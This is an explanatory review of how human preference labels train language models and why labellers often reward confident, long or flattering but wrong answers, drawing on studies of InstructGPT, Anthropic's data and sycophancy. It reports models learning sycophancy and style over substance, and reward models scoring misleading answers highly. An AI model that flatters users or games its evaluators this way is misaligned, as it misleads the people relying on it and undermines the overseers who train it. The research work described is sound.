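# Expert and crowd-sourced preference labels for AI alignment: can reviewers tell the best response from a merely convincing one?

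## What is a preference label, and who gives it?

A preference label is a record that a person judged one response to a prompt better than another, sometimes with a note of how much better. Developers of language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, collect large numbers of these labels and train the models on them. Developers first train a model to predict the next word of a text. After this stage, called pre-training, the model tends to reproduce the patterns in its training texts, including false and offensive ones. Preference labels let developers push it towards responses that people find helpful and honest without first defining those words.

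The research literature calls the people who give preference labels annotators, raters, evaluators or labellers. Preference labelling depends on whether they can tell which of two responses is better. This is fairly easy for a birthday message but much harder for a question about tax or the dose of a drug, because a labeller who does not know the answer must judge mostly by how the response reads.

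### From one prompt to a trained model

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reproduces the instructions that the AI company Anthropic wrote for its labellers. In one example, a user with a cat asks how to introduce a new dog. Response A recommends a slow, controlled introduction, a safe space for each animal, and professional help if serious problems arise. Response B opens with a statistic about multi-pet households, then recommends feeding the animals side by side at every meal, a technique it presents as never failing. B sounds more authoritative, but Anthropic warned its labellers that the statistic was made up and the advice was wrong.

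When a labeller picks one of two responses, the dataset records the prompt, the preferred response and the rejected response, but not the labeller's reasons. Anthropic's screen did let labellers mark the strength of their preference, but the researchers used this only to discard comparisons with the weakest mark. They gave the rest equal weight, however strong the preference.

The next stage uses the labels to train a reward model, a second model that scores responses. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI first fine-tuned its GPT-3 model on responses written by labellers. Labellers then ranked four to nine model responses for each of some 33,000 prompts, which gave 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. Training adjusted the reward model until it tended to score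 the preferred response in each pair above the rejected one.

In the last stage, the language model writes responses to further prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable. A penalty keeps the language model from drifting too far from its starting point, because the reward model's scores are reliable only for text similar to what the labellers saw. This stage uses no human labels. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Labellers preferred responses from InstructGPT, which was trained this way, to GPT-3's in about 85% of comparisons.

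Training therefore amplifies whatever labellers reward. If they often choose responses like B, the reward model will score confident statistics highly and the language model will produce more of them. Ouyang and colleagues suspected a milder case of this in InstructGPT, which hedged at length when a user asked what happens to a pumpkin hit by a cannonball. They had told labellers to reward admissions of uncertainty.

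Some developers leave out the reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced direct preference optimisation, which trains the language model itself to raise the probability of each preferred response relative to the rejected one. The method measures both changes against the starting model and uses the ratio of new to old probability as a score.

### How a choice becomes a score

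The link between labels and scores is a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two responses. If the scores are equal, the probability that labellers prefer A is 50%, and it rises towards 100% as A's score increases relative to B's. The gap between the scores can be calculated from this probability, P, as ln(P / (1 − P)). If labellers prefer A 70% of the time, the gap is ln(0.7 / 0.3), or about 0.85. If they prefer A 90% of the time, it is about 2.2. The formula is still standard; for example, *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) uses it to define human preference.

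Only the difference between scores has meaning. Adding five to the score of every response to a prompt changes no probabilities, so a high score alone does not show that a response is good, let alone true.

Ouyang and colleagues report that a single person labelled most of their comparisons, so a 70% preference comes from many similar pairs. For each label, the reward model receives a penalty equal to −ln of the probability it gave to the labeller's choice. Suppose labellers compare a cautious response with a brash one in 100 pairs and pick the cautious one 70 times. If the reward model scores the cautious response 0.85 higher, the penalty is 0.36 on each of those 70 pairs and 1.20 on each of the other 30, an average of 0.61. The average would be 0.69 with a gap of zero and 0.76 with a gap of 2.2. Training therefore brings the gap near 0.85, which matches the labellers' habits.

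Bai and colleagues tested this by comparing their reward models' score gaps with crowd workers' choices on pairs held back from training. Reward models trained only on helpfulness labels followed the formula very closely, while those trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness labels were slightly under-confident. The method did well, but the test measured only how accurately it forecasts what a group of crowd workers will choose. If seven in ten workers are misled into choosing response B, a reward model that gives B a lead of 0.85 is working as its designers intended.

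In an example from the same research, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic wrote two responses to a question about how US presidential elections work. One admitted ignorance and suggested a web search. The other was a fluent account of the Electoral College that gave the wrong number of electors (270 instead of 538) and the wrong threshold for victory (250 instead of 270). The researchers judged the honest admission better, but the reward model scored the faulty account far higher. The reward model matched the researchers' verdict in 86% of cases on this test, and this was the worst of its three confident failures. The researchers also point out that people had written the faulty answer, while the reward model had trained only on text from language models. Still, in all three failures the reward model scored a polished but misleading response above an honest but unhelpful one.

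The formula is also limited because it gives each response one score, whoever is judging. A 70% preference for A could mean that every labeller leans mildly towards A, or that seven in ten are certain that A is better and the other three are certain that B is. The score gap is 0.85 in both cases.

### Measuring agreement

Researchers often judge labels by how far labellers agree. The simplest measure, percentage agreement, is the share of pairs on which two labellers make the same choice. It flatters them, because two people tossing coins would also match on half the pairs. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

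kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two labellers agree on 70% of pairs, close to the 73% that Ouyang and colleagues reported, and chance would give 50%, then kappa is (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.4. This means their agreement is two fifths of the way from chance to perfect.

Chance agreement can be higher than 50%. Suppose both labellers habitually pick the first response on the screen for 80% of pairs. They would then match by chance 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the time, and the same 70% agreement would give a kappa of only about 0.06. Kappa can therefore reveal some agreement that comes from habit, but not shared mistakes, because two labellers who fall for the same wrong answers raise both raw agreement and kappa.

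### Who the labellers are

Anonymous users are at one end of the range. Lodoen and Orchard (2025), in *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, include a screenshot of ChatGPT asking a user to choose between two responses. They presume, without a confirming statement from OpenAI, that such choices are used to train a future reward model. Such a choice comes with no evidence that the user knows the subject.

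Crowd workers are people whom developers recruit through an open online platform without proof of subject knowledge. Many projects screen them. According to *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023), some also employ "super raters" to secure the quality of the labels. For certain tasks developers look for a particular skill, such as fluency in both languages for translation. Developers choose expert labellers for their training or work experience in the subject of the prompt, such as a physician for a medical question or a programmer for code. There is no common threshold for expertise. Developers may use a degree, a professional licence, years of practice or a test score as the criterion, and different people qualify under each.

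Two projects from 2022 left unusually full accounts of their recruitment. For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the data company Scale AI. Ouyang and colleagues selected them on four grounds:

- agreement with the researchers about which texts were sensitive, meaning toxic, sexual, political or otherwise likely to provoke strong feelings;
- agreement with the researchers' rankings of model responses;
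- the quality of the candidate's own written responses to sensitive prompts, which the researchers scored from 1 to 7;
- the candidate's own account of the topics and cultural groups for which they could recognise sensitive speech.

The researchers applied soft cutoffs of 75% for the two agreement tests and 6 out of 7 for the writing, then made the final choice by judgement. None of the criteria tested whether a candidate knew any chemistry or law. Instead, OpenAI told labellers, as a general rule, to skip items that required expertise they lacked. That is sensible for each item, but it presumably left specialised questions with fewer labels, and it relied on labellers noticing the gaps in their own knowledge. The labels also depended on OpenAI's instructions, which put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness while training labels were being collected and reversed that order only for the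 final evaluations.

Anthropic collected its helpfulness and harmlessness data differently. It invited US workers with a "master" qualification on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to talk with its models and choose the better response at each turn (or, in the harmlessness task, the more harmful one). Roughly 20 workers produced about 80% of the data. Bai and colleagues spot-checked how sophisticated and varied the workers' conversations were, kept the workers they liked, and added others from Upwork after a similar light check. They did not filter workers by agreement with the researchers. They conjectured that people who wrote well would also judge well, and hoped that the variety of a crowd would make up for the lack of intensive checking.

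Anthropic's researchers also had a practical reason to select workers for their writing instead of filtering them by agreement. In open-ended conversations, workers who raised harder topics often got lower agreement scores, so such a filter could have removed the people worth keeping. But good writing is weak evidence of knowledge. Of 28 selected workers who answered a survey, four had a graduate or professional degree. Anthropic told its workers that "lying isn't helpful" and asked them to check facts, but the researchers did not expect much checking. Workers often preferred responses containing web links that did not work.

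These accounts show that two influential early datasets came from small groups of people who were not chosen for subject knowledge. Both accounts describe past hiring, so they are not a guide to whom these companies hire today.

### What the labeller is there to do

Whether that was a mistake depends on the labeller's job. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes three possible jobs: extension, evidence and authority. Under extension, labellers apply the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to decide. A labeller who departs from what the designers would have chosen has made an error, and the designers may overrule it. Under evidence, labellers tell the designers something they do not know, either about a fact or about what a community believes, so ignoring them would be irrational. Under authority, labellers have standing to settle a question because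 they represent the public, and their decision gives the designers a reason to comply even if the designers disagree.

Coyne derives different recruitment and checking rules from each job. The table lists these rules. Evidence has two rows because its two forms require different people. A gold label is an answer that a study treats as correct.

| Labeller's job | Whom to recruit | Sort of question to ask | Checks | Split votes |
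|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the designers do | Which response fits company policy? | The designers' gold labels; agreement | Treat as noise |
| Evidence about facts | People with knowledge of the subject | Given what you know, is this true? | Agreement | A single verdict is usually enough |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or good judges of local opinion | Would most people find this offensive? | Avoid agreement and gold labels | Keep the percentages |
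| Authority | A random, representative sample | Should the system be able to produce this? | Avoid agreement and gold labels | Open; majority rule is one starting point |

Coyne classifies InstructGPT as extension, because its researchers picked labellers who agreed with them and said they were training the model to their own preferences. That is fair, though Ouyang and colleagues also name the labellers and OpenAI's customers as people whose preferences shaped the result. He classifies Anthropic's project as evidence, and treats its emphasis on sophisticated conversation as a qualification to judge. It may be one for questions of taste or tact, but it is a poor substitute for knowing the answer to a question of fact.

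Expertise matters most where the standard for a good answer does not depend on what anyone believes. Coyne's example is the dose of a medicine. A hundred people who have never learned the dose can report which answer sounds right, but a larger crowd helps only if its members are individually more likely to be right than wrong. Someone trained in pharmacology knows things the crowd does not. The same reasoning can apply under extension. If the designers want the model to be accurate, labellers serve them best by judging the facts correctly, and Coyne accepts that the designers should then recruit for that ability rather than for resemblance to themselves.

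According to Coyne, the community's own attitudes determine whether a chatbot may repeat an offensive word from a popular song. A panel of linguists would know more about the word's history but would still poorly represent the people who might take offence. A representative crowd is better suited to the question. A 70–30 split among its members is itself the result, and a majority vote would discard it. However, the labellers do not always need to match the population's proportions. To find out who a response could harm, Coyne argues for including a wide range of people over matching those proportions exactly, since people outside a group often fail to foresee what will hurt it.

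Coyne thinks the public deserves binding input on politically controversial choices, such as whether a chatbot should say who won the 2020 US presidential election or decline to discuss it, even though the answer is a matter of fact. One objection is that labellers can hardly have authority over the designers they work for and take instructions from. Coyne replies that governments set up independent agencies with power over the governments themselves. The analogy holds only if a company chooses its labellers at random or as a representative sample and commits to following their decisions. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic did so in 2022.

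Many prompts mix these kinds of question. Coyne mainly recommends asking about accuracy, offensiveness and style separately and choosing labellers to suit each, though he concedes that someone must still decide how much each answer counts. For the dog-and-cat prompt, a vet could say whether it is safe to feed the two animals side by side, and any pet owner could say which response is kinder in tone. A labeller who only picks the better response gives a single answer to both questions.

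## What makes a wrong answer look right to a reviewer?

A labeller can see within seconds that a response is fluent, detailed, well organised and confident. Checking whether it is correct takes longer, because it means looking up a source, running the code or working through the sum. Labellers with many responses to judge save effort by relying on the visible qualities. This probably works well enough for human writing, because people seldom write a polished page on a subject they know nothing about, but language models can easily do so. A persuasive wrong answer is an incorrect response that labellers tend to accept, or even prefer to a correct one.

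Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, tested how far labellers' overall scores reflect different kinds of error. They listed ten:

- in the writing: grammar or spelling mistakes, needless repetition, and harmful or offensive content;
- in carrying out the request: refusing a reasonable one, ignoring instructions about format or length, going off topic, and exceeding what a chatbot can do, such as offering to make a phone call;
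- in the content: factual errors, misreporting information from the prompt (which the researchers call inconsistency), and self-contradiction.

The test used 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Four language models of the time wrote most of them and people wrote the rest. Crowd workers from Prolific, an online platform for paid research participants, marked each type of error as present or absent. Different workers rated the same responses from 1 to 5 using whatever criteria they thought important. Using separate groups mattered because the workers who had checked for errors also gave overall scores, and their scores followed the errors more closely.

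The researchers estimated how much each type of error lowered the independent overall score. Refusals lowered it most, and factual errors and inconsistencies lowered it much less. Four types had no measurable effect, but they were also the rarest. The workers may have cared little about false statements, or they may not have noticed them. The analysis cannot separate these explanations, particularly because its record of errors also came from crowd workers, who may have missed some. They agreed less about facts than about other things. Their score on Gwet's AC1, an agreement measure related to Cohen's kappa on which 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.64 for factual errors and 0.94 for refusals.

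As an attention check, the same experiment included some pairs with a response that a model had written for a different prompt. Workers rated this response below its partner more than 97% of the time, so nearly all of them were reading. However, they also marked these misplaced responses as containing more factual errors and self-contradictions. Being paired with the wrong prompt doesn't make a response less accurate, and the instructions had told workers to judge facts regardless of the request. Hosking and colleagues suspect that workers form an early impression of the whole response and then find errors to match it. If so, a good first impression should make errors harder to find.

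### Confident wording

In a second experiment, the researchers varied the style of the responses by starting most prompts with an instruction to answer assertively, cautiously, in simple words or in complex technical language. Crowd workers judged the 1,500 responses without seeing these instructions, and a separate group confirmed that the responses had the intended styles.

An instruction to sound authoritative might also change how many errors a model makes, so the three researchers checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves and used their own judgments as the expert standard. They took more care than the crowd, but they knew the experiment's purpose and concede that their ratings are not strictly unbiased. The table shows the share of responses, excluding refusals, in which each group marked a factual error.

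| Instruction to the model | Crowd workers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

Crowd workers marked errors about a fifth as often as the researchers did in ordinary responses, more than half as often in cautious ones, and less than a tenth as often in assertive ones. The researchers checked only about 60 responses of each type, so the rise in their error rate from 20.3% to 24.6% reflects two or three responses and may be chance. The evidence is stronger for the widening gap between the workers' and researchers' rates. Inconsistency errors follow the same pattern: crowd workers marked them in 5.0% of ordinary responses and 2.6% of assertive ones, while the researchers found them in 15.2% and 19.3%. Workers also marked fewer errors in responses that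 other workers had rated as assertive, whatever instruction the model had received.

The crowd workers were asked to check facts using Wikipedia or Google. But they earned £0.60 per pair of responses, at a median rate of just over £13 an hour, so they typically spent less than three minutes on each pair. That is little time to look for seven kinds of error in two responses, let alone verify every step of a recipe.

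Assertiveness also correlated with overall quality scores (0.68), as did complexity (0.53). These correlations are weaker evidence of bias than the table, because the cautious responses were often worse in other ways. The cautious instruction raised refusals from 3.5% to 24%. When a user asked for a sloe gin recipe, one cautious response admitted to knowing little about it and explained how to make regular gin instead, so a labeller would have had good reason to mark it down.

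Information about who wrote a text can also affect judgement. *Label Over Logic?* (2026) reports that source labels bias people's judgements of fallacies more than language models' judgements. People who saw no source label were less confident when judging a fallacious comment than a sound one, but this difference was no longer significant when a label attributed the comment to a human, an AI system or both. People's ratings of the logic itself tracked the fallacies better than their confidence did, so a reviewer's confidence is a poor warning of error.

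### Length and polish

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) isolated the effect of length by holding the answer fixed and changing only how much text surrounded it. The 301 participants, all in the United States, read answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o to exam-style or trivia questions and estimated the probability that each answer was right. In the main test of style, answers came with a long explanation, a short one or none. The median length was 64 to 115 words for long explanations and 24 to 34 words for short ones, depending on the model.

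People trusted answers with long explanations more than those with short ones, and trusted bare answers least. The probability that a person gave more confidence to a randomly chosen correct answer than to a randomly chosen incorrect one was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for bare answers, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. A statistical test moderately favoured there being no real difference between the two. The extra text therefore raised trust in wrong answers along with right ones.

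Most participants lacked the knowledge to judge the answers independently. On the multiple-choice questions, they went along with the model 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right in 39% of those cases. The experiment suggests why a long wrong answer could beat a short correct one, but participants rated one answer at a time, so it does not show how often this happens.

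Longer text can also carry other signs of competence, such as an overview, a list and a tidy conclusion. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained smaller open models on ChatGPT's responses to a broad range of questions. About 70 crowd workers compared these models' responses to 255 prompts with ChatGPT's own, without knowing which model had written which. They rated about 70% of the imitations as equal to ChatGPT's responses or better.

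On standard tests of factual knowledge, coding and problem solving, however, the imitation models scored no better than the same models before this training, and sometimes worse. In one example, a user asked how one family of machine-learning algorithms improves on another. Both responses opened with an overview, listed the differences and ended with a summary. ChatGPT's was mostly correct, while the imitation's sounded just as authoritative but was wrong throughout. The researchers concluded that their models had learned ChatGPT's style without its knowledge, and that crowd workers without expertise or much time could miss the difference. GPT-4's ratings followed the same trends as the crowd's.

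The study found that a preference test can miss a large gap in knowledge, but the 70% is not the share of wrong answers that fooled the workers. The figure includes ties, and the workers judged different prompts from those in the standard tests. The researchers had also removed coding prompts because crowd workers could not review them reliably. On some of the remaining prompts, the imitations may have been about as good as ChatGPT, since they had learned in training to follow instructions and stay on task.

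People with relevant skills and the means to check an answer can still accept a wrong one. In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023) recruited 12 programmers to compare ChatGPT's answers with human answers from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers help one another. Across 56 pairs, the programmers preferred the human answer 65% of the time and rated human answers as more correct, with an average score of 4.41 out of 5 compared with 3.21 for ChatGPT's. But they judged 39% of the wrong ChatGPT answers to be correct. The share of wrong responses that labellers accept as correct is called the false positive rate.

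The 12 participants had better means of checking answers than those in the other studies. All of them copied code from at least one answer and tested it on their own computers, and seven looked up unfamiliar terms or documentation. They tended to miss errors when checking would have required running a program or reading long documentation. They correctly identified which answer came from ChatGPT 81% of the time, so its answers did not need to pass as human to be convincing.

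Seven of the 12 programmers said they had accepted wrong answers because the explanations were logical, comprehensive and readable. Six blamed their own lack of expertise. However, Kabir and colleagues found no significant relationship between a programmer's expertise in the topic and missed errors. With only 12 people, the study could easily have missed a real relationship.

The same research compared the language of 2,000 pairs of answers. ChatGPT's were more formal and analytical, while the human ones used more casual phrases such as "I guess" and warned more often of a solution's side effects. Such phrases give a reader some idea of where to be careful. The researchers found errors in 52% of the 517 ChatGPT answers they examined, but those answers came from GPT-3.5, which OpenAI has long since replaced. The programmers' explanations for being misled are less likely to be out of date,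 since better models also write fluently when they are wrong.

### Citations that nobody opens

Citations should make a response easier to check, but they also make it look well researched to readers who never follow the links. Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) examined this in *Search Arena*, using 12,652 votes they collected on a public website over seven weeks in spring 2025. Users asked their own questions and chose between responses from two unnamed models that could search the web.

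To see what influenced the votes, they added a term to the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B) + β × d)

Here r(A) and r(B) are the general strengths of the two models, and d is the difference between the responses in some feature, such as the number of citations, on a normalised scale. The coefficient β measures how strongly the feature is associated with winning. β was 0.33 for length and 0.21 for the number of citations.

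The researchers then used a language model to check, in about 800 conversations, whether cited pages supported the claims attached to them. β was 0.29 for supporting citations and 0.27 for irrelevant ones. Between two equally strong models, a one-unit lead in either kind raises a response's chance of winning from 50% to about 57%. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect.

Irrelevant citations were not always easy to recognise, because some led to pages on a related topic and some claims differed only subtly from the page's content. A user would have had to open the page and compare it with the response. If the language model that checked the citations often confused supporting with irrelevant ones, the two coefficients would be closer than they should be. Nobody varied the citations deliberately, so the study cannot establish that they caused the votes. Responses with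 more links may have been better in ways that the formula does not capture. Still, the votes contain no sign that users rewarded supporting citations much more than irrelevant ones.

### Agreement with the user

People also like to hear that they are right. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, at the expense of truth or the users' own interests. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for its source in Anthropic's helpfulness labels. The users had labelled the responses themselves, so a response could win a vote by flattering the labeller.

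Researchers used GPT-4 to compare 15,000 pairs of responses on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or assertive. They then fitted a statistical model to predict from these features which response crowd workers preferred. It was right for 71.3% of the pairs not used to fit it, about as good as a large reward model trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors that workers would prefer a response, though truthfulness helped too. No single feature changed the chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points, so agreeing with the user gave a response a modest advantage.

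A second experiment tested cases where agreeing with the user meant being wrong. The researchers collected 266 misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for comment. For each misconception, a model generated 4,096 responses that agreed with the user, and the researchers kept the one that a reward model scored highest. This made the wrong answers unusually persuasive. The researchers compared them with two kinds of correct answer, a bare correction and a correction with an explanation.

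The reward model behind Claude 2, Anthropic's 2023 model, scored the sycophantic response above the bare correction for 95% of the misconceptions. The explained correction usually scored above the sycophantic response, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic response scored higher 45% of the time. Corrections therefore did far better when they included an explanation. These percentages describe a reward model trained partly on human labels, not the share of people who were misled.

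In the human test, five crowd workers without internet access compared each sycophantic response with the explained correction. They tended to choose the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. The workers were not the users who held the mistaken beliefs, so the wrong response could persuade them only on its merits, not through flattery. Sharma and colleagues had expected independent judges to be more reliable than the users, so their result suggests that removing flattery does not solve the problem when labellers lack the knowledge to spot the error.

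Newer work has narrowed the claim about flattery. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) reports that Cheng and colleagues found slightly more sycophancy in preferred than in rejected responses across four datasets. The paper's own analysis used a grader that considered whether the user's claim was valid. Across three collections of preference labels, including Anthropic's, preferred responses were somewhat more validating on average, with many ties, and the largest gaps often came where agreeing was appropriate. Counting agreeable responses alone would therefore mistake some sound choices for bias, such as when a labeller chooses a response that agrees with a user who is right.

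### What a penalty on style would cost

Marking down responses for being long, confident or full of links risks penalizing good ones, because these features often accompany real quality. In *Search Arena*, the coefficient for length was 0.33 across all prompts but only 0.16 for requests to look up a fact. Users apparently valued detail more when the question called for it. A uniform penalty on length could therefore push a model towards thin answers to complicated questions.

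Reviewers' apparent preference for citations may also be partly a preference for better research, since models with more search material cited more sources. Miroyan and colleagues found that one model won 63.9% of its comparisons with a large amount of search material and 57.6% with a medium amount. Citing Wikipedia was associated with losing, which could look like prejudice but may have a sensible cause. After reading the rejected responses, the researchers suggested that the Wikipedia articles were often too broad for the question or unsuited to recent events.

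Technical language can put readers off, but it is not necessarily a sign of bluffing. In an experiment, Hosking and colleagues found factual errors in 18.6% of responses written in complex language and 25.0% of those in simple language, although crd workers reported errors at nearly the same rate in both. The sample is too small to show that complex responses are generally more accurate, but it gives no reason to penalise them.

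*What Wins a Vote?* (2026) analysed public votes on Compar:IA, a French website for comparing chatbots. Models that used more bold type, lists and headings tended to have higher ratings. The correlation was 0.60, and still 0.46 after a statistical correction for style. Formatting may sway voters, or stronger models may organise their answers better. The votes aren't enough to determine how much each explanation contributes. That would take an experiment that varies the presentation while keeping the content fixed.

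Confident wording can be useful if it tracks accuracy. In experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, the probabilities that models assigned to their own answers separated right from wrong fairly well, scoring 0.75 to 0.78 on a measure where 0.5 is guessing. People who read the models' ordinary explanations scored only about 0.6. The researchers then selected the cases in which the wording matched the model's probability, with answers opening "I am not sure" when it was low and "I am sure" when it was high. In those cases, people's confidence followed the accuracy of the answers more closely. Penalising all confident wording would discard this information. The matched wording made participants better at recognising doubtful answers, but it did not help them answer more of the multiple-choice questions correctly themselves, as most did not know enough to replace a doubtful answer with a correct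 one.

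## Does agreement among labellers show that they are right?

Developers rarely have a correct answer to compare each label with, so they usually check labels by measuring how often labellers agree. If one response is better and two labellers choose differently, one of them must be wrong, so low agreement is a useful warning. High agreement is harder to interpret, because labellers who fall for the same persuasive wrong answer also agree.

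A labeller can agree with other labellers or with the developer's researchers, or repeat a choice a few days later, and still be wrong. Only a comparison with a gold label can show that the choice is correct.

### Published agreement figures

Researchers have published agreement figures since the first experiments with preference labels. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early OpenAI project, reports that the researchers agreed with their hired labellers 38% of the time when judging sentiment and 46% of the time when judging summaries, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), OpenAI's labellers chose between two summaries of a Reddit post, so guessing would have given 50%.

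Newer datasets cover chatbot responses. In *HREF* (2024), four native English speakers with at least a bachelor's degree judged each pair of responses. *TaP* (2025) reports agreement on 300 pairs, for which labellers could also declare a tie. Wu's *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) cites an agreement rate of 63% for Anthropic's 2022 data. The table lists these figures alongside those for InstructGPT.

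| Source | Whose choices | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| *Learning to summarize from human feedback* | Two labellers | 72% |
| | A labeller and a researcher | 77% |
| | Two researchers | 73% |
| Ouyang and colleagues (InstructGPT) | Two labellers who supplied training data | 72.6% |
| | Two labellers who did not | 77.3% |
| Bai and colleagues (Anthropic) | A crowd worker and a researcher | about 63% |
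| *HREF* | One labeller and the other three | 67.0% |
| *TaP* | Two labellers | nearly 80% |

If chance agreement is 50%, the figures from 63% to 77.3% correspond to kappas of about 0.26 to 0.55, well short of perfect agreement.

Agreement depends heavily on which pairs are compared, so the table does not rank the projects by quality. In the summarisation project, the least proficient labellers matched the researchers about 65% of the time on the hardest comparisons, where the same model had written both summaries. The best labellers matched them about 85% of the time on the easiest comparisons, where a person had written one of the two.

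Agreement also depends on what labellers are asked to judge. *Safe RLHF* (2023) reports that crowd workers agreed on 69.0% of pairs when they judged helpfulness alone and 66.5% when they judged safety alone. Agreement fell to 61.7% when they gave a single overall preference, probably because they weighed the two qualities differently.

Very high percentage agreement can also be very weak evidence that labellers are right. *PairPref* (2026) presents test situations for deciding when a chatbot should apply a user's stored preferences. In one check, two labellers decided whether each of 200 pairs of situations made a properly controlled comparison. One accepted all 200 and the other accepted 199, so they agreed 99.5% of the time. But kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance, was 0, because someone who accepted every pair without reading it would have agreed with the second labeller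 just as often.

### Agreement with the developer

OpenAI screened the labellers who supplied InstructGPT's training data, partly for agreement with its researchers. It hired a second group from the same vendors without a screening test, and this group agreed with one another more often (77.3% of the time, against 72.6% for the screened group). This is weak evidence that the unscreened labellers were better, because the gap more likely reflects some other difference between the groups, such as the difficulty of the pairs they saw.

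In OpenAI's summarisation project, labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, slightly more often than the researchers agreed with each other. The margins of error were 2 and 4 percentage points, so the difference may be chance, but the way OpenAI trained and selected labellers could also have produced it. During training, labellers saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. OpenAI kept those who passed a threshold for speed and agreement, and dismissed the weakest performers as the project went on. The agreement shows that labellers had learned to choose as the researchers did, which is a success if their job is to apply the researchers' judgement. It doesn't show whether the researchers chose well.

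The researchers agreed with each other on 65% to 80% of comparisons, depending on difficulty, and on about 95% when they discussed them. Discussion may have brought out details that one of them had overlooked, but it may also have led one to defer to another, which would raise agreement without making anyone more accurate.

Using the same labellers for training and testing adds a further risk. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* calls this practice "perilous", because a model can learn to exploit the labellers' peculiarities and so score well with them. OpenAI therefore had InstructGPT evaluated by its unscreened group, whose members ranked the models much as the original labellers had.

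Ouyang and colleagues also split the original labellers into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted 72.4% of the choices of labellers in the training groups and 69.6% of the choices of those in the fifth. The labels evidently captured more than a few people's quirks. But both sets of labellers may share a preference for confident prose, just as they share an ability to recognise accuracy, so this test could not have exposed a weakness they had in common.

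### What agreement implies about accuracy

Suppose that one response in each pair is correct, and that two labellers each choose it with probability p, independently of each other. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

If two labellers independently choose the better of two responses, each with probability p, they agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². The 72.6% agreement among InstructGPT's labellers would then give a p of about 0.84 or 0.16, so agreement alone doesn't show whether labellers are usually right or usually wrong.

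For most questions, it is sensible to assume that labellers who agree are usually right, but persuasive wrong answers are an exception. Two labellers who each independently have a 70% chance of choosing correctly agree on 58% of pairs. If a wrong answer is so convincing that each has only a 10% chance, they agree on 82%. A developer who kept only the pairs with high agreement would then favour those on which labellers did worst.

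Agreement among language models doesn't show that they are right either. *TaP* reports that models agreed with one another on more than 90% of the sampled pairs, more often than people did. It concludes that model labels reliably reflect human preferences, not that they are correct. Models trained on similar texts may have learned the same misconceptions.

*HumanAgencyBench* (2025) compared a model with a crowd more directly. It had 468 Prolific workers assess 900 chatbot responses, with about five assessments of each. Agreement was measured by alpha, on which 1 is perfect. Individual workers scored only 0.320 for agreement with the average of the others, while OpenAI's o3 model scored 0.583 for agreement with the workers' average. The researchers did not assume that the crowd was correct. When they examined cases where o3 and the workers differed, they tended to side with o3, and suggested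 that the workers may have lacked knowledge or time. This inspection was informal, so it is weak evidence that o3 was right, but it illustrates why the crowd's average could not establish which assessments were correct.

### Would the same person choose the same response again?

Most projects collect one label per pair and never show the pair to the same person again. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) is an exception. Its participants compared pairs of chatbot responses to their own past questions, only one of which drew on stored information about them. Ten participants returned after three days and judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier answers.

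Participants preferred the same response again in 51 of the 75 comparisons (68.0%). They repeated their choice 73.9% of the time when they had first called a response "much better", and 58.6% of the time (17 of 29) when they had called it "slightly better". These figures are imprecise because there were so few participants, and some of those who changed their answer may have switched to "about the same" rather than to the other response. The questions also concerned personal taste. Even so, the result suggests that a mild preference is a weak basis for a training label. The researchers later tested their reward models only on pairs with a strong preference.

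*Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that some labels do not record a preference at all. It draws on research into opinion surveys, where people often answer questions on which they have no opinion. Political scientists call these answers non-attitudes. Someone who gives one may answer quite differently when asked again months later.

The researchers looked for similar behaviour in PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot responses from 1 to 100. They found 44 cases where one person's scores for an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points, and classified 25 of them as non-attitudes. One labeller scored a chatbot's reply to "Hello" three times, at 10, 50 and 100. The researchers selected these cases for their inconsistency, so the cases do not show how common the problem is. Among 683 near-duplicate items that the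 same person scored, including the identical ones, about 20% had scores at least 15 points apart.

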